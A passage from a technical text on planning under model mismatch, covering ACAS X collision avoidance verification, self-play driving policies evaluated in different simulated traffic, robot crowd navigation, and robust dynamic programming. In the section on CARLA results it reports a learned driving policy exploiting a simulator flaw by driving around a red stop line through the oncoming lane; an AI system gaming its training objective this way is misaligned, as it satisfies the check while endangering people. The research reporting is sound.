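The joint policy also has a weakness, because its planning model assumes that both aircraft know the same state. In one simulated encounter with sensor errors, each aircraft's system estimated that its own aircraft was the higher one. Both pilots received instructions to descend, and the aircraft passed 15 feet apart vertically and 356 feet apart horizontally. When one aircraft's system chose the instructions for both pilots in the same encounter, the aircraft passed safely.

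### Formal checks of ACAS X

Simulated encounters can miss a rare failure. Formal verification avoids this by calculating or proving what happens in every case a model allows, but the result applies only to that model.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied this approach to an earlier published version of ACAS X. They rebuilt its planning model, in which pilots respond at random, and computed the policy. They then tested the policy in models that divide altitude and vertical rate more finely. The NMAC probability fell as the grid became finer, mostly because of the finer altitude steps. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the coarse planning grid overstates the risk.

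In the model, the highest NMAC probability from any starting state 40 seconds ahead was 0.00069. If the pilot always responded immediately, it was 0.000000023, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the risk in the model therefore came from slow responses, which fits the results of the pilot experiments. The most likely failure with an immediate response required an intruder that first climbed faster and then slowed its climb just as the other aircraft began to descend.

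The analysis also revealed behaviour that might surprise a pilot. When both aircraft were level and within 100 feet of the same altitude, with less than about 12 seconds left, the system was certain to reach a point at which it gave no advisory even though the chance of an NMAC was above 10%. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute this to the costs used in planning. From a normal starting state, the chance of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3%. They also found encounters in which the system issued an advisory, withdrew it and then issued another a second later. The planner's penalty for reversals applied only to direct changes from one advisory to its opposite, so an opposite advisory issued after a pause counted as a new alert.

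These checks could find flaws in the costs and the grid, but they provide little evidence about robustness to other models, because Von Essen and Giannakopoulou changed only the resolution and kept the same assumptions about pilots and aircraft motion.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used a different model, with continuous motion and no probabilities. The ACAS X table has more than 29 million regions between its grid points, too many for a direct proof. So for each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which following it is guaranteed to prevent an NMAC, and checked the proofs with a theorem prover. They then compared these safe positions and speeds with the advisories in the table.

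For example, suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and the pilot responds to a climb advisory at once, accelerating at a quarter of g. The aircraft gains 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds it takes to reach 1,500 feet per minute, then needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 feet. The advisory is therefore safe only if more than about 5.6 seconds remain before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. A pilot who climbs faster than advised is also safe, because the intruder is further below. The full model adds a response delay and allows encounters that aren't head-on.

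Jeannin and colleagues found cases where advisories from the then-current version of ACAS X conflicted with their theorem. In these cases, a pilot could follow the advisory and still have a near mid-air collision. This isn't always a design error, because ACAS X is designed to accept some risk to avoid needless alerts, and it can correct an advisory later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also worked out when an advisory is safe provided that a suitable correction follows. This extension revealed more unexpected behaviour, particularly in advisories that only prohibit climbing or descending.

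Their guarantees depend on strong assumptions too. The pilot has to comply within a set delay, and the intruder has to keep a constant vertical rate. The theorem doesn't cover either of the failures described in detail above, the one from 2010 and the one found by von Essen and Giannakopoulou, because in both the intruder changed its vertical rate during the encounter. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, make the same criticism of earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X in general, arguing that severe restrictions on the intruder's manoeuvres limit how far the guarantees apply in real airspace.

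### ACAS X in 2026

There is little flight experience to compare with these simulations because the changeover from TCAS has barely begun. The 2010 and 2011 simulations tested prototypes, so their NMAC rates don't apply to the equipment now entering service. Their comparisons between planning models are more likely to apply.

Measuring the missing rates in flight would be slow. If the real rates were 70 NMACs per million encounters with ACAS X and 143 with TCAS, as in the radar-based test with TCAS sensors, it would take about 160,000 comparable encounters with each system for the expected difference to reach even two standard errors. Those encounters would include about 11 NMACs with ACAS X and 23 with TCAS.

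## What experiments on driving and robot navigation found

A driving policy can predict its own car's motion fairly well, but other people's reactions are harder to predict. If the car edges into a gap, the driver behind may brake, keep going or speed up, and the risk of a collision depends on which they do. Simulation is a good way to study the effect of wrong predictions, because researchers can change the program that moves the other cars and keep the roads, starting positions and policy the same. Driving researchers usually call the policy a *planner*, and the traffic it trained in is part of its planning model.

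### Three ways to simulate other drivers

The simplest way to simulate the other traffic is to replay a recording, so that every other car follows the path a real car once took. This traffic is realistic as long as the tested car does what the recorded driver did. If it drives more slowly, the car behind may run into it, which a real driver would usually avoid. *CaRL* (2025) points out that even standing still can lead to a collision. Replay also hides some errors. When the tested car cuts in front of another car, that car doesn't brake hard in response, so the test can't show what the braking would have caused further back.

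Researchers often deal with the false collisions by counting a collision only if the tested car is at fault, as when it drives into a car ahead. This usually excludes being hit from behind. It only partly fixes the problem, because a replayed car that cuts in abruptly is also ahead at the moment of contact, so that collision still counts.

Another way is to give the other cars a rule. The usual one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for how a driver follows the car in front:

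acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the desired gap, which grows with speed. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) set a to 1 m/s², v₀ to 15 m/s and s* to 1 metre plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds. At a steady 10 m/s, the desired gap is 16 metres, and the car settles about 18 metres behind the one in front. If another car at the same speed cuts in 8 metres ahead, the formula gives a braking rate of 3.2 m/s².

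The IDM formula leaves out a car approaching from a side road because that car is not ahead in the lane, so the IDM car keeps accelerating toward the junction. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) shows an IDM car at a junction that sticks to the centre of its lane and turns into the tested car's path, where a person would have steered slightly around it. IDM traffic can therefore create collisions at junctions. Tests with IDM traffic also miss the danger of lane changes and cut-ins, because the IDM cars only follow their lanes.

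The third way is to train a neural network on recorded driving and have it control the other cars, updating its predictions every fraction of a second. These learned agents can yield, nudge and change lanes. But small prediction errors can build up until the cars drift off the road or behave in ways that don't appear in any recording.

Peng and colleagues tested one planner in eight-second runs on a set of difficult scenarios, with five kinds of traffic. The tested car's collision rate was 1.5% with replayed cars, 2.3% with IDM cars, and 1.5% and 1.8% with two learned models that kept updating their predictions. It was 8.9% with a learned model that predicted all eight seconds at once and never updated. The set has at most 280 scenarios, so chance could explain the differences among the four lower rates, but not the 8.9% rate. A learned traffic model that doesn't react to the tested car can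 evidently be much worse than replaying recorded traffic.

### The same planners in different traffic

nuPlan is a widely used benchmark built from 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. It scores each run from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, and a severe collision brings the score to zero. The scores therefore reflect collisions only partly.

*MDG* (2025) gives nuPlan scores for replayed and IDM traffic. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, simulates several ways of following its lane, using IDM to control its own speed, and picks the one it rates best. It scored 92.8 with replayed cars and 92.1 with IDM cars. Diffusion Planner, a neural network that imitates recorded drivers, fell from 89.9 to 82.8. The planner in *CaRL*, which is also learned, but from rewards instead of by imitation, fell only from 93.9 to 93.1.

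Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM cars with learned agents and tested the same planners again. On the difficult scenarios, the ranking reversed:

| Planner | Score in IDM traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with learned adjustments) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM used as a planner (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 |
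| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| The recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The last row helps check whether the simulated traffic is realistic. A person drove that path through real traffic, so a realistic simulator should give it a high score. In IDM traffic it scored lower than two of the planners, which suggests that the IDM cars got in its way.

The new ranking is not necessarily the right one. Peng and colleagues use learned agents only for the cars that interact most with the tested car, and the rest follow their recordings. The traffic therefore stays close to the recording, which favours a planner that drives like the recorded driver. Diffusion Planner also has much the same design as the learned agents, so some of its gain may come from driving among agents that resemble it. One learned planner, which works from images of the road scene, fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.1.

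On a random sample of scenarios, the traffic model mattered less. PDM-Closed fell from 91.6 to 90.6 and stayed in first place, while Diffusion Planner rose from 83.2 to 88.5. Most driving involves little negotiation, so how the traffic model handles it makes little difference.

### Self-play and unfamiliar drivers

In *self-play*, every car in the simulation runs the same policy, so they all improve together. Nobody has to record or program the other drivers, but the cars can settle on conventions that people don't share.

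In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and built 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. A line on the side road marked where that car should give way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scenario. The two cars avoid each other because they run the same policy, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

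Distelzweig and colleagues measured how much this matters by running five planners in eight kinds of traffic. They used 1,000 highly interactive scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The table shows the percentage of runs with an at-fault collision in five of the eight kinds of traffic. It also shows how often each planner reached its destination in IDM traffic. SMART is a network that imitates recorded drivers, and the cautious cars run a self-play policy with settings that favour safety.

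| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed traffic | Cautious traffic | Reached goal (IDM traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 5.1 | 80% |
| PDM-Closed | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 25% |
| IDM | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 15% |
| SMART | 3.5 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 35.7 | 34% |
| PDM-Closed with self-play as fallback | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 77% |

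The self-play planner has a collision rate of 0.5% in the traffic it trained in, which is its predicted risk. Its measured risk is eight times as high with IDM cars and about forty times as high with replayed cars. Among the planners compared, it has the second-lowest collision rate in the traffic it trained in and the highest in replayed traffic.

Replayed traffic is harder for every planner here because the other cars never make room. PDM-Closed can serve as a baseline, as TCAS did in the aircraft tests. Its collision rate rose by only about 2 percentage points between self-play and replayed traffic, compared with 21 for the self-play planner. But PDM-Closed is a weaker baseline than TCAS because it can't change lanes and usually gets stuck before reaching its destination, which gives it fewer chances to collide.

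Every planner collided more often with the cautious cars, which hang back and yield, than with IDM cars. SMART had at-fault collisions in more than a third of its runs. A planner that has learned to predict assertive driving can run into a cautious car in front that is still waiting, because it predicted that the car would move off.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the self-play planner at intervals during 100 billion steps of driving experience. Its collision rate in its own traffic stayed near zero, while its rate in IDM traffic stayed about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement with more training.

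### How many of the collisions were avoidable

To separate the effect of model mismatch from the difficulty of the test traffic, we need a planner that trained in that traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a self-play policy had an at-fault collision rate of 2.1% with replayed cars, on 10,000 random scenarios it had not trained on. Policies that trained directly against replayed cars had rates of 0.2–0.3%. Most of the self-play policy's at-fault collisions were therefore avoidable in that traffic, and happened because it had trained with copies of itself instead of replayed cars.

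The policies trained against recordings also collided when driving among copies of themselves, at a rate of 0.8–1.2%. Recorded cars never respond to other cars, so these policies had no practice with drivers who do.

When each policy is tested among copies of itself, each faces different traffic, so the collision rates from these tests don't rank the policies in a common evaluation model. SMART collided in 6.1% of cases among its own copies and in 4.4% with replayed cars. The self-play policy showed the opposite pattern, colliding in 1.0% of cases among its own copies and in 2.7% with replayed cars.

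Cornelisse and colleagues also kept self-play but penalised the policy for straying too far from a simple imitation of human drivers. Using thirty minutes of recorded driving for the imitation cut the at-fault collision rate with replayed cars from 2.1% to 0.7%. The collisions also became milder. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when an impact changes a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph. This happened in 23% of the original policy's collisions, compared with 2% for the best version with human data, which had an at-fault rate of 0.6%. The original policy drove fast and through narrow gaps, which works when every other driver does the same.

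Absolute collision rates differ considerably between the two studies. Distelzweig and colleagues also ran 1,000 random scenarios from the same dataset, and their self-play planner had at-fault collisions with replayed cars in 9.5% of them, more than four times the rate that Cornelisse and colleagues found. The studies differ in training and in details such as how fault is assigned, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them.

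### When the scenarios also become harder

Some tests change the scenarios but keep the same traffic model. When Cornelisse and colleagues switched from random scenarios to the 200 most difficult interactive ones, the at-fault rate of the policies with human data rose from about 0.7% to 2.1–2.8%. The other cars followed recordings in both tests, so the increase comes from harder encounters rather than a change in the traffic model. In some of these encounters, a replayed car cuts in so late that hardly any manoeuvre could avoid it.

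Distelzweig and colleagues changed both, so we can see how the two effects combine. These are the at-fault collision rates of their self-play planner:

| Traffic | Random scenarios | Interactive scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| IDM | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Replayed | 9.5% | 21.2% |

With familiar drivers, the harder scenarios raised the collision probability by 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance in 1,000 runs. With unfamiliar drivers, the harder scenarios raised it by 3 to 12 points. A wrong model of other drivers does the most harm when the outcome depends on what those drivers do, so testing on ordinary driving can miss most of the problem.

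Scenario difficulty can change rankings too. On nuPlan's standard scenarios with IDM cars, PDM-Closed scored 92 and the self-play planner scored 67. On interPlan, a set of 80 hand-designed scenarios, both scored 42. The traffic model doesn't explain PDM-Closed's 50-point drop, because interPlan also uses IDM cars. PDM-Closed lost points mainly because it made little progress along its route, while its collision subscore fell only from 98 to 91.

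### Robots in crowds

Robots that move among pedestrians face the same problem at lower speeds. In ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a common pedestrian model, two agents on a collision course each make half of the necessary swerve. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach head-on and must move a total of 60 cm sideways to pass. A robot trained among ORCA pedestrians can learn to move only 30 cm, because the pedestrian always moves the other 30 cm. If the pedestrian is a recording, or a real person looking at a phone, the pedestrian doesn't react to the robot and the two collide.

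Another common type is the social-force model, in which nearby people repel each other more strongly as they get closer. A social-force pedestrian might move only 20 cm before meeting the robot. The robot would then be 10 cm short, even though this pedestrian does react to it.

A robot that trained with pedestrians who never react would move 60 cm. It would be safe in all three cases, as long as the robot and the pedestrian didn't dodge to the same side. Among ORCA pedestrians, its only loss would be moving 30 cm farther than necessary. As with the pilot's delay, optimistic assumptions about other people lead to collisions. Pessimistic assumptions lead to wasted effort, which can be serious in a dense crowd, where a robot that expects no cooperation may find no safe way forward and stop.

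But a policy can also learn risky behavior from simulated pedestrians who never react. Sisask and colleagues used a simulator in which each pedestrian follows a path fixed in advance. They tested their driving policy in 64 scenarios with a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The vehicle stopped in 14% of them, crossed in front of the pedestrian in 15% and crossed just behind in 71%. Crossing behind is safe if the pedestrian always keeps walking, but a real person might hesitate or turn back.

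### A self-play policy that transferred well

The best evidence that a policy can stay safe in unfamiliar simulators comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Gigaflow, a very fast driving simulator, to train a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without any human data. They tested it without further training on nuPlan, CARLA and Waymax, three benchmarks that differ in their maps, their scoring and the rules that move the other cars. The policy beat the best previous planner on each benchmark, even where that planner was designed or trained for the benchmark.

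On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The team reviewed them and judged that none was the policy's fault. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other cars that ran red lights. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or about 0.4%. The team judged that five of these were avoidable and the policy's fault. More than half of the 187 were caused by IDM cars, some of which swerved into the tested car. In most of the others, the car was already touching something when the scenario began. Sisask and colleagues list a collision rate of 0.61% for the recorded human drives on Waymax. Rates below that are hard to interpret because many of the remaining collisions come from errors in the benchmark.

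In Gigaflow's own simulator, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents. The Waymax scenarios are under 100 metres each, so they total less than 4,410 km. The policy had five at-fault collisions in that distance, or more than one per 900 km. That is over 3,000 times the rate in Gigaflow's simulator, but mismatch between the simulators is only one of several possible reasons. The long-distance test used reduced noise and set every car to prioritize safety, while the Waymax scenarios start in the middle of recorded traffic, with errors in what the car can see. The policy still outperformed other planners in the new simulators, but its incident rate in the original simulator is weak evidence of its rate elsewhere.

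Cusumano-Towner and colleagues credit the scale of the training and the variety and uncertainty in the simulated world. Each simulated driver has its own priorities, so some are careful, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. A driver can't observe the others' priorities, so it has to be ready for all of them. The simulator also adds noise to each car's observations and movement. In effect, the planning model gives some probability to many kinds of driver, as the ACAS X model does to different pilot delays. Scale seems to matter as well, because the policy mastered many difficult manoeuvres only after 90 million km or more.

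Other results suggest that variety alone isn't enough. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a self-play policy with randomly varied priorities. In its normal driving style, it had at-fault collisions in 3.7% of the interactive scenarios with IDM cars, compared with 4.0% for their ordinary self-play planner. The policy with varied priorities trained for about a tenth as many steps as Gigaflow's, and its simulator differed in other ways, so it's unclear what was missing.

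Self-play may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained only with replayed and IDM cars to one that also trained with up to ten copies of itself. Their average scores over six tests were about the same.

Sisask and colleagues set out to build a system similar to Gigaflow's, with open software and a network a tenth of the size. On CARLA's standard test routes, their better policy scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. But its collisions with other vehicles were about as rare as Gigaflow's, and most of the lost points came from traffic lights, stop signs and leaving the route or the road. In 84% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line, which CARLA penalises and their training simulator did not. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a flaw in that simulator, which was its planning model.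 The simulator penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car went around it through the oncoming lane.

On Waymax, which counts every collision, the same policy collided in 2.2% of scenarios, about five times Gigaflow's rate. The policy transferred well to one simulator but poorly to another, so a good result in a single new simulator is limited evidence of robustness.

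### Steering, grip and real roads

The car can also differ from the model. In Sisask and colleagues' early experiments, policies took sharp curves at impossible speeds because the simulator did not limit grip. On a real road, the highest speed in a curve of radius r is √(μgr), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravitational acceleration. For a 30-metre curve, this is 70 km/h with μ = 1.3 and 52 km/h with μ = 0.7. They added this limit to the simulator and varied μ between 0.7 and 1.3 without giving the policy its value. A car that enters a curve too fast then runs wide, which creates an incentive to slow down.

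They also multiplied each steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. In CARLA, where the car responds to the controls in a more complicated way, policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. This is probably because a policy that always gets exactly the steering angle it commands never has to learn to correct a wrong one. The result shows that wrong dynamics can ruin a policy, but it doesn't measure how much they add to the collision risk, because failing to make progress is different from colliding.

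Evidence from real roads is scarcer. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that policies trained by self-play in its simulator work in new cities and datasets without retraining, but those tests are simulations too. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), few simulation-trained policies have driven full-size vehicles without further training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say their policy would need methods for transferring it from simulation to reality, and a much more accurate model of what the car's sensors detect, before anyone could judge it on the road. Sisask and colleagues want their policy to drive in Tartu eventually, but consider its collision rate still too high. Their simulator also gives the policy exact information about every nearby vehicle, even one hidden behind a wall.

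## Planning against the worst of several models

Nearly all the policies so far were planned in one transition model, and their weaknesses appeared only when researchers tested them in others. Engineers who can list several plausible models in advance can use all of them during planning. *Robust dynamic programming* does this by charging each action the highest cost that any model in the list predicts for it:

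J_k(s) = min over a of max over i of [ c(s, a) + Σ T_i(s, a, s′) J_{k−1}(s′) ].

T_1, T_2 and so on are the transition models, and the rest is the ordinary recursion. *Policy Validation* suggests the method for policies that turn out too sensitive to the planner's assumptions. In the textbook's version, the cost function can also differ between models.

### One update and what it guarantees

Suppose an aircraft can take action A or action B, and is afterwards either clear of the intruder or still close to it. The collision probability is 0 from the clear state and 0.1 from the close one, and we ignore alert penalties. In model 1, the aircraft is still close with probability 0.01 after A and 0.04 after B. In model 2, these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.06. Multiplying by 0.1 gives the risks:

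| Action | Risk in model 1 | Risk in model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Ordinary planning in model 1 picks A. Robust planning picks B and carries 0.006 back to the previous step as the risk of being in this state. Choosing B instead of A adds 0.003 to the risk if model 1 is right and reduces it by 0.014 if model 2 is right. A planner that averaged over the models would pick A only if it gave model 1 a probability above 82%. Robust planning doesn't need such a probability, which helps when nobody can supply one, but it also gives a far-fetched model as much weight as a likely one.

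In return, the policy's expected cost in the true model is at most J_k(s), provided that for every state and action, the true next-state probabilities match those of a listed model or a weighted average of several. The proof is by induction on k, the number of steps left. With no steps left, the cost is zero in every model. If the bound holds with k − 1 steps left, the true expected cost with k steps left is at most c(s, a) plus the true average of J_{k−1}. That average is no larger than the maximum over the listed models, which is used to compute J_k(s). When a collision costs 1 and no other cost is negative, J_k(s) is also an upper bound on the collision probability.

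If the true model is outside the set, the worst-case guarantee doesn't apply. But adding models for safety can make the policy worse. Suppose that doing nothing has a risk of 0.10, and that an alert reduces the risk to 0.01 for a penalty of 0.01. The total of risk and penalty is 0.10 without the alert and 0.02 with it, so the planner alerts. Now add a model in which the risk is 0.50 whatever the system does. The worst-case totals become 0.50 without the alert and 0.51 with it, so the robust planner stops alerting, because the alert adds a penalty without reducing the worst-case risk.

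### Sets of models around an estimate

A robust planner's *ambiguity set* is the set of transition models it guards against. The set can be a short list, and planning with K models takes about K times as much computation as planning with one. More often it contains every distribution within some distance of an estimate, and the choice of distance determines which errors the plan protects against.

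With total variation distance, an amount of probability up to the radius can move to any state, including a collision. With a radius of 0.05 around model 1 in the example, the worst case moves 0.05 from the clear state to a collision whichever action the aircraft takes, so the risks become 0.051 for A and 0.054 for B. The planner still picks A but predicts a much higher risk. The decision could change only if the radius were larger for A than for B, to reflect that the effects of A are less well known.

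The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability moves. A small error in altitude therefore uses much less of the allowance than a jump of 1,000 feet, which suits physical quantities. Using this distance requires deciding how to compare different variables, such as how many feet of altitude count as much as one foot per second of vertical rate.

Relative entropy, the average log-likelihood ratio from the section on limits, has the closest connection to statistics. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out how to plan with it. For each state and action, the planner has to find the distribution p that makes the average of J_{k−1} as high as possible while its relative entropy with respect to the estimate q stays below a limit t. The solution always has the form

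p(s′) proportional to q(s′) e^(J_{k−1}(s′)/γ).

It makes costly states more likely and cheap ones less likely, and the single number γ controls how strongly. The worst-case average is

min over γ > 0 of [ γt + γ log Σ q(s′) e^(J_{k−1}(s′)/γ) ].

The search is now over one number, γ, instead of thousands of probabilities. The expression in brackets is convex in γ, so a computer can find its minimum by repeatedly halving an interval.

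Robust planning takes moderately more computing than ordinary planning. In Iyengar's timings, which used a closely related set of models, it took about twice as long with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000. Both methods made about the same number of passes through the states. He cautioned that neither program was optimised.

### Setting the size from data

The limit t can come from the data behind the estimate. For n observations of an action, Iyengar sets t to a quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by 2n. If a manoeuvre failed in 10 of 1,000 trials and we want 95% confidence, the quantile is 3.84 and t is 0.0019. The highest failure probability in the set is then 0.017, compared with the estimated 0.010.

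Iyengar's set excludes any distribution in which an outcome missing from the data can occur, which is an especially serious flaw for collision avoidance. The estimated probability of such an outcome is zero, so any distribution that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far from the estimate. The planner described earlier preferred an escape manoeuvre with no failures in ten trials to a well-tested one. With Iyengar's set, the worst-case risk of that manoeuvre is still zero, so the robust planner makes the same mistake.

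Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a *likelihood* set, which swaps the two distributions in the relative entropy. It contains every p that makes the data nearly as likely as the estimate does. For a manoeuvre with no failures in ten trials, the same 95% chi-squared rule gives a worst case of about 0.17. If the well-tested manoeuvre failed in 50 of 1,000 trials, its worst case is 0.065. The robust planner now picks the well-tested manoeuvre, and the regret of 5 percentage points disappears. However, the chi-squared rule is rough for ten trials, and the 95% applies to each manoeuvre separately. A guarantee for the whole policy requires a region that contains all the unknown probabilities at once. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) builds its set this way from an observed history.

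Iyengar advised against sets that cap the error in each transition probability, because they have no basis in statistical theory and their size is nearly impossible to choose sensibly. However, they are attractive for computation. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that policy iteration, a standard planning method, solves problems with these sets in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

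Iyengar measured how much reward is lost by planning for the worst case, using randomly generated problems in which the only decision was when to stop a process and collect the reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy collected about 15% less than the ordinary policy in the estimated model, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. He suggested that the loss was small because the two policies differed in only a few critical states. He did only three such simulation runs and called them preliminary.

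Robust planning can improve average reward even when the true model is not chosen to be the worst one. Li and colleagues tested this in their two-step problem by drawing the true model at random from the set. When the set was large, the robust policy still earned more on average than the policy planned for the training model. In that problem, almost any error in the training model lowered the reward of the action that looked best in it, so random errors were nearly as harmful as worst-case ones. Robust planning has a smaller average benefit where errors are as likely to help as to hurt.

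### Rectangularity

The recursion takes a separate maximum for every state and action, so the worst model can change from step to step. A set of models that allows all these combinations is called *rectangular*. Assuming the set is rectangular makes dynamic programming possible, but it can also make the result far too pessimistic.

Suppose an aircraft flies a route in two steps. An east wind endangers it only in step 1 and a west wind only in step 2, with a collision probability of 0.01 in each case. Nobody knows which wind will blow, but it will stay the same for the whole flight. The risk is therefore 0.01 in either wind. The robust calculation combines an east wind in step 1 with a west wind in step 2, and arrives at

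0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

Exaggerating the risk can also lead to a worse decision. If another route has a risk of 0.015 in both winds, the robust planner chooses it, although the original route is safer in either wind. The exaggeration grows with the number of steps. On a route of 40 steps, each with its own dangerous wind direction, the calculated risk is 0.33, but the true worst case is still 0.01.

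Iyengar gives an example with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is 1/3. The rectangular version allows a different assumption about the 60 unknown balls at each stage. If all 60 are assumed to be green at the first stage, the ball is not green with probability 1/3. If all 60 are assumed to be blue at the second stage, a ball that isn't green is red with probability 1/3. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 1/9 for red, which no urn with these contents could produce.

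Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how quickly the unknown quantity changes. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, with data networks, where messages return long before conditions change. In an aircraft encounter, gusts and lapses of attention can vary from one second to the next, while the aircraft's maximum climb rate stays the same.

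For problems without a fixed end, Iyengar proved that if a policy always takes the same action in a given state, its worst-case value is the same whether the model can change between visits to that state or has to stay fixed. This doesn't help with the wind, because the two steps are different states and the problem comes from treating them as unrelated. Li and Shapiro (2023) analyse more generally how planning against one fixed unknown model relates to a game in which the model can change at each step, and what rectangularity contributes.

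A weaker form of the assumption, called s-rectangular, lets the worst model depend on the state but not on the action. The stronger form, called sa-rectangular, lets it depend on both. Suppose climbing has a risk of 0.02 in model 1 and none in model 2, and descending has the reverse. If the worst model can depend on the action, both actions have a worst case of 0.02. If one model has to apply to both actions, tossing a coin between them gives a risk of 0.01 in either model. Some sets that look more general are equivalent to rectangular sets for evaluating a policy, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction with the same title as the 2010 article.

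Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that in the rectangular game, the worst-case cost is the same whether the planner or its opponent commits first. A robust policy is therefore also optimal for a single pessimistic model, built from the worst choice for each state and action. Engineers can check whether that model makes physical sense. They can also evaluate the finished policy separately under each constant wind, which would give the correct risk of 0.01. This corrects the risk estimate but doesn't change the policy, which the planner chose using the exaggerated figures.

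### Coupled sets and their cost

The direct remedy is to constrain the errors in different states jointly. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits how many states can deviate from the estimated model. If the estimated model of the two-step flight has no wind and no risk, and at most one step can deviate from it, the worst case is 0.01, which is the correct value.

Without some restriction of this kind on the coupling, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Nilim and El Ghaoui considered the problem too hard to solve directly and accepted the rectangular version as an upper limit on its cost. The 2012 paper's approach is tractable in one of the two versions it considers. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows how to rewrite the adaptive version as a game in which both sides see everything. One way to picture this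 is to include the number of remaining deviations in the state. With up to five deviations, a table of 8.7 million states becomes six copies, or about 52 million states. The resulting policy depends on how many deviations have already happened, which a real system would often not know.

A limit on the number of deviations suits faults that occur separately, such as occasional sensor failures, but is poorly suited to systematic errors. If real pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes, the model is wrong in nearly every state where an advisory is active, so a set that allows five deviations doesn't contain the true model. A single shared parameter, such as one unknown average delay for all states, would describe this error better, but the resulting set isn't rectangular either.

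### Robust planning for aircraft

In their 2011 report, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos applied the recursion to their collision avoidance policy with a short list of three models. These differed only in the vertical noise, which was 4, 6 or 8 ft/s². They then tested the policies in the radar-based encounter model:

| System | Penalty per alert | Probability of an NMAC | Probability of an alert |
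|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 0.0113 | 92.9% |
| Ordinary policy | 0.01 | 0.000875 | 93.2% |
| Robust policy | 0.01 | 0.000295 | 96.3% |
| Robust policy | 0.10 | 0.0029 | 83.1% |

With the same alert penalty, robust planning cut the NMAC probability by two thirds. In a million encounters, it prevented 580 NMACs and added about 31,000 alerts, or 53 extra alerts per NMAC prevented. The planner's penalty for an NMAC is 100 times its penalty for an alert, so the robust policy also had the lower total penalty, leaving aside the smaller penalties for strengthening and reversing advisories.

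The ordinary policy's rate is the best from a range of planning-noise settings, so no single noise level that the researchers tried did as well as the combination of three. This is probably because noise can make two aircraft on a collision course drift apart, but can also make two that would just miss each other drift together. The robust planner can assume low noise in the first case, where drift would help, and high noise in the second, where it would harm. No single setting does both. If this explanation is right, rectangularity was useful here, even though real aircraft don't change their noise level to suit the situation.

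Some of the improvement may come from alerting more often. An ordinary policy with a lower alert penalty would also alert more and have fewer NMACs, but the report doesn't include one with a 96.3% alert rate in these encounters. The table also has no ordinary policy with a penalty of 0.10, so its last row shows the effect of a higher penalty on a robust policy, not the effect of robust planning. The robust policy with that penalty had about a quarter as many NMACs as TCAS, and its alert rate was 10 percentage points lower.

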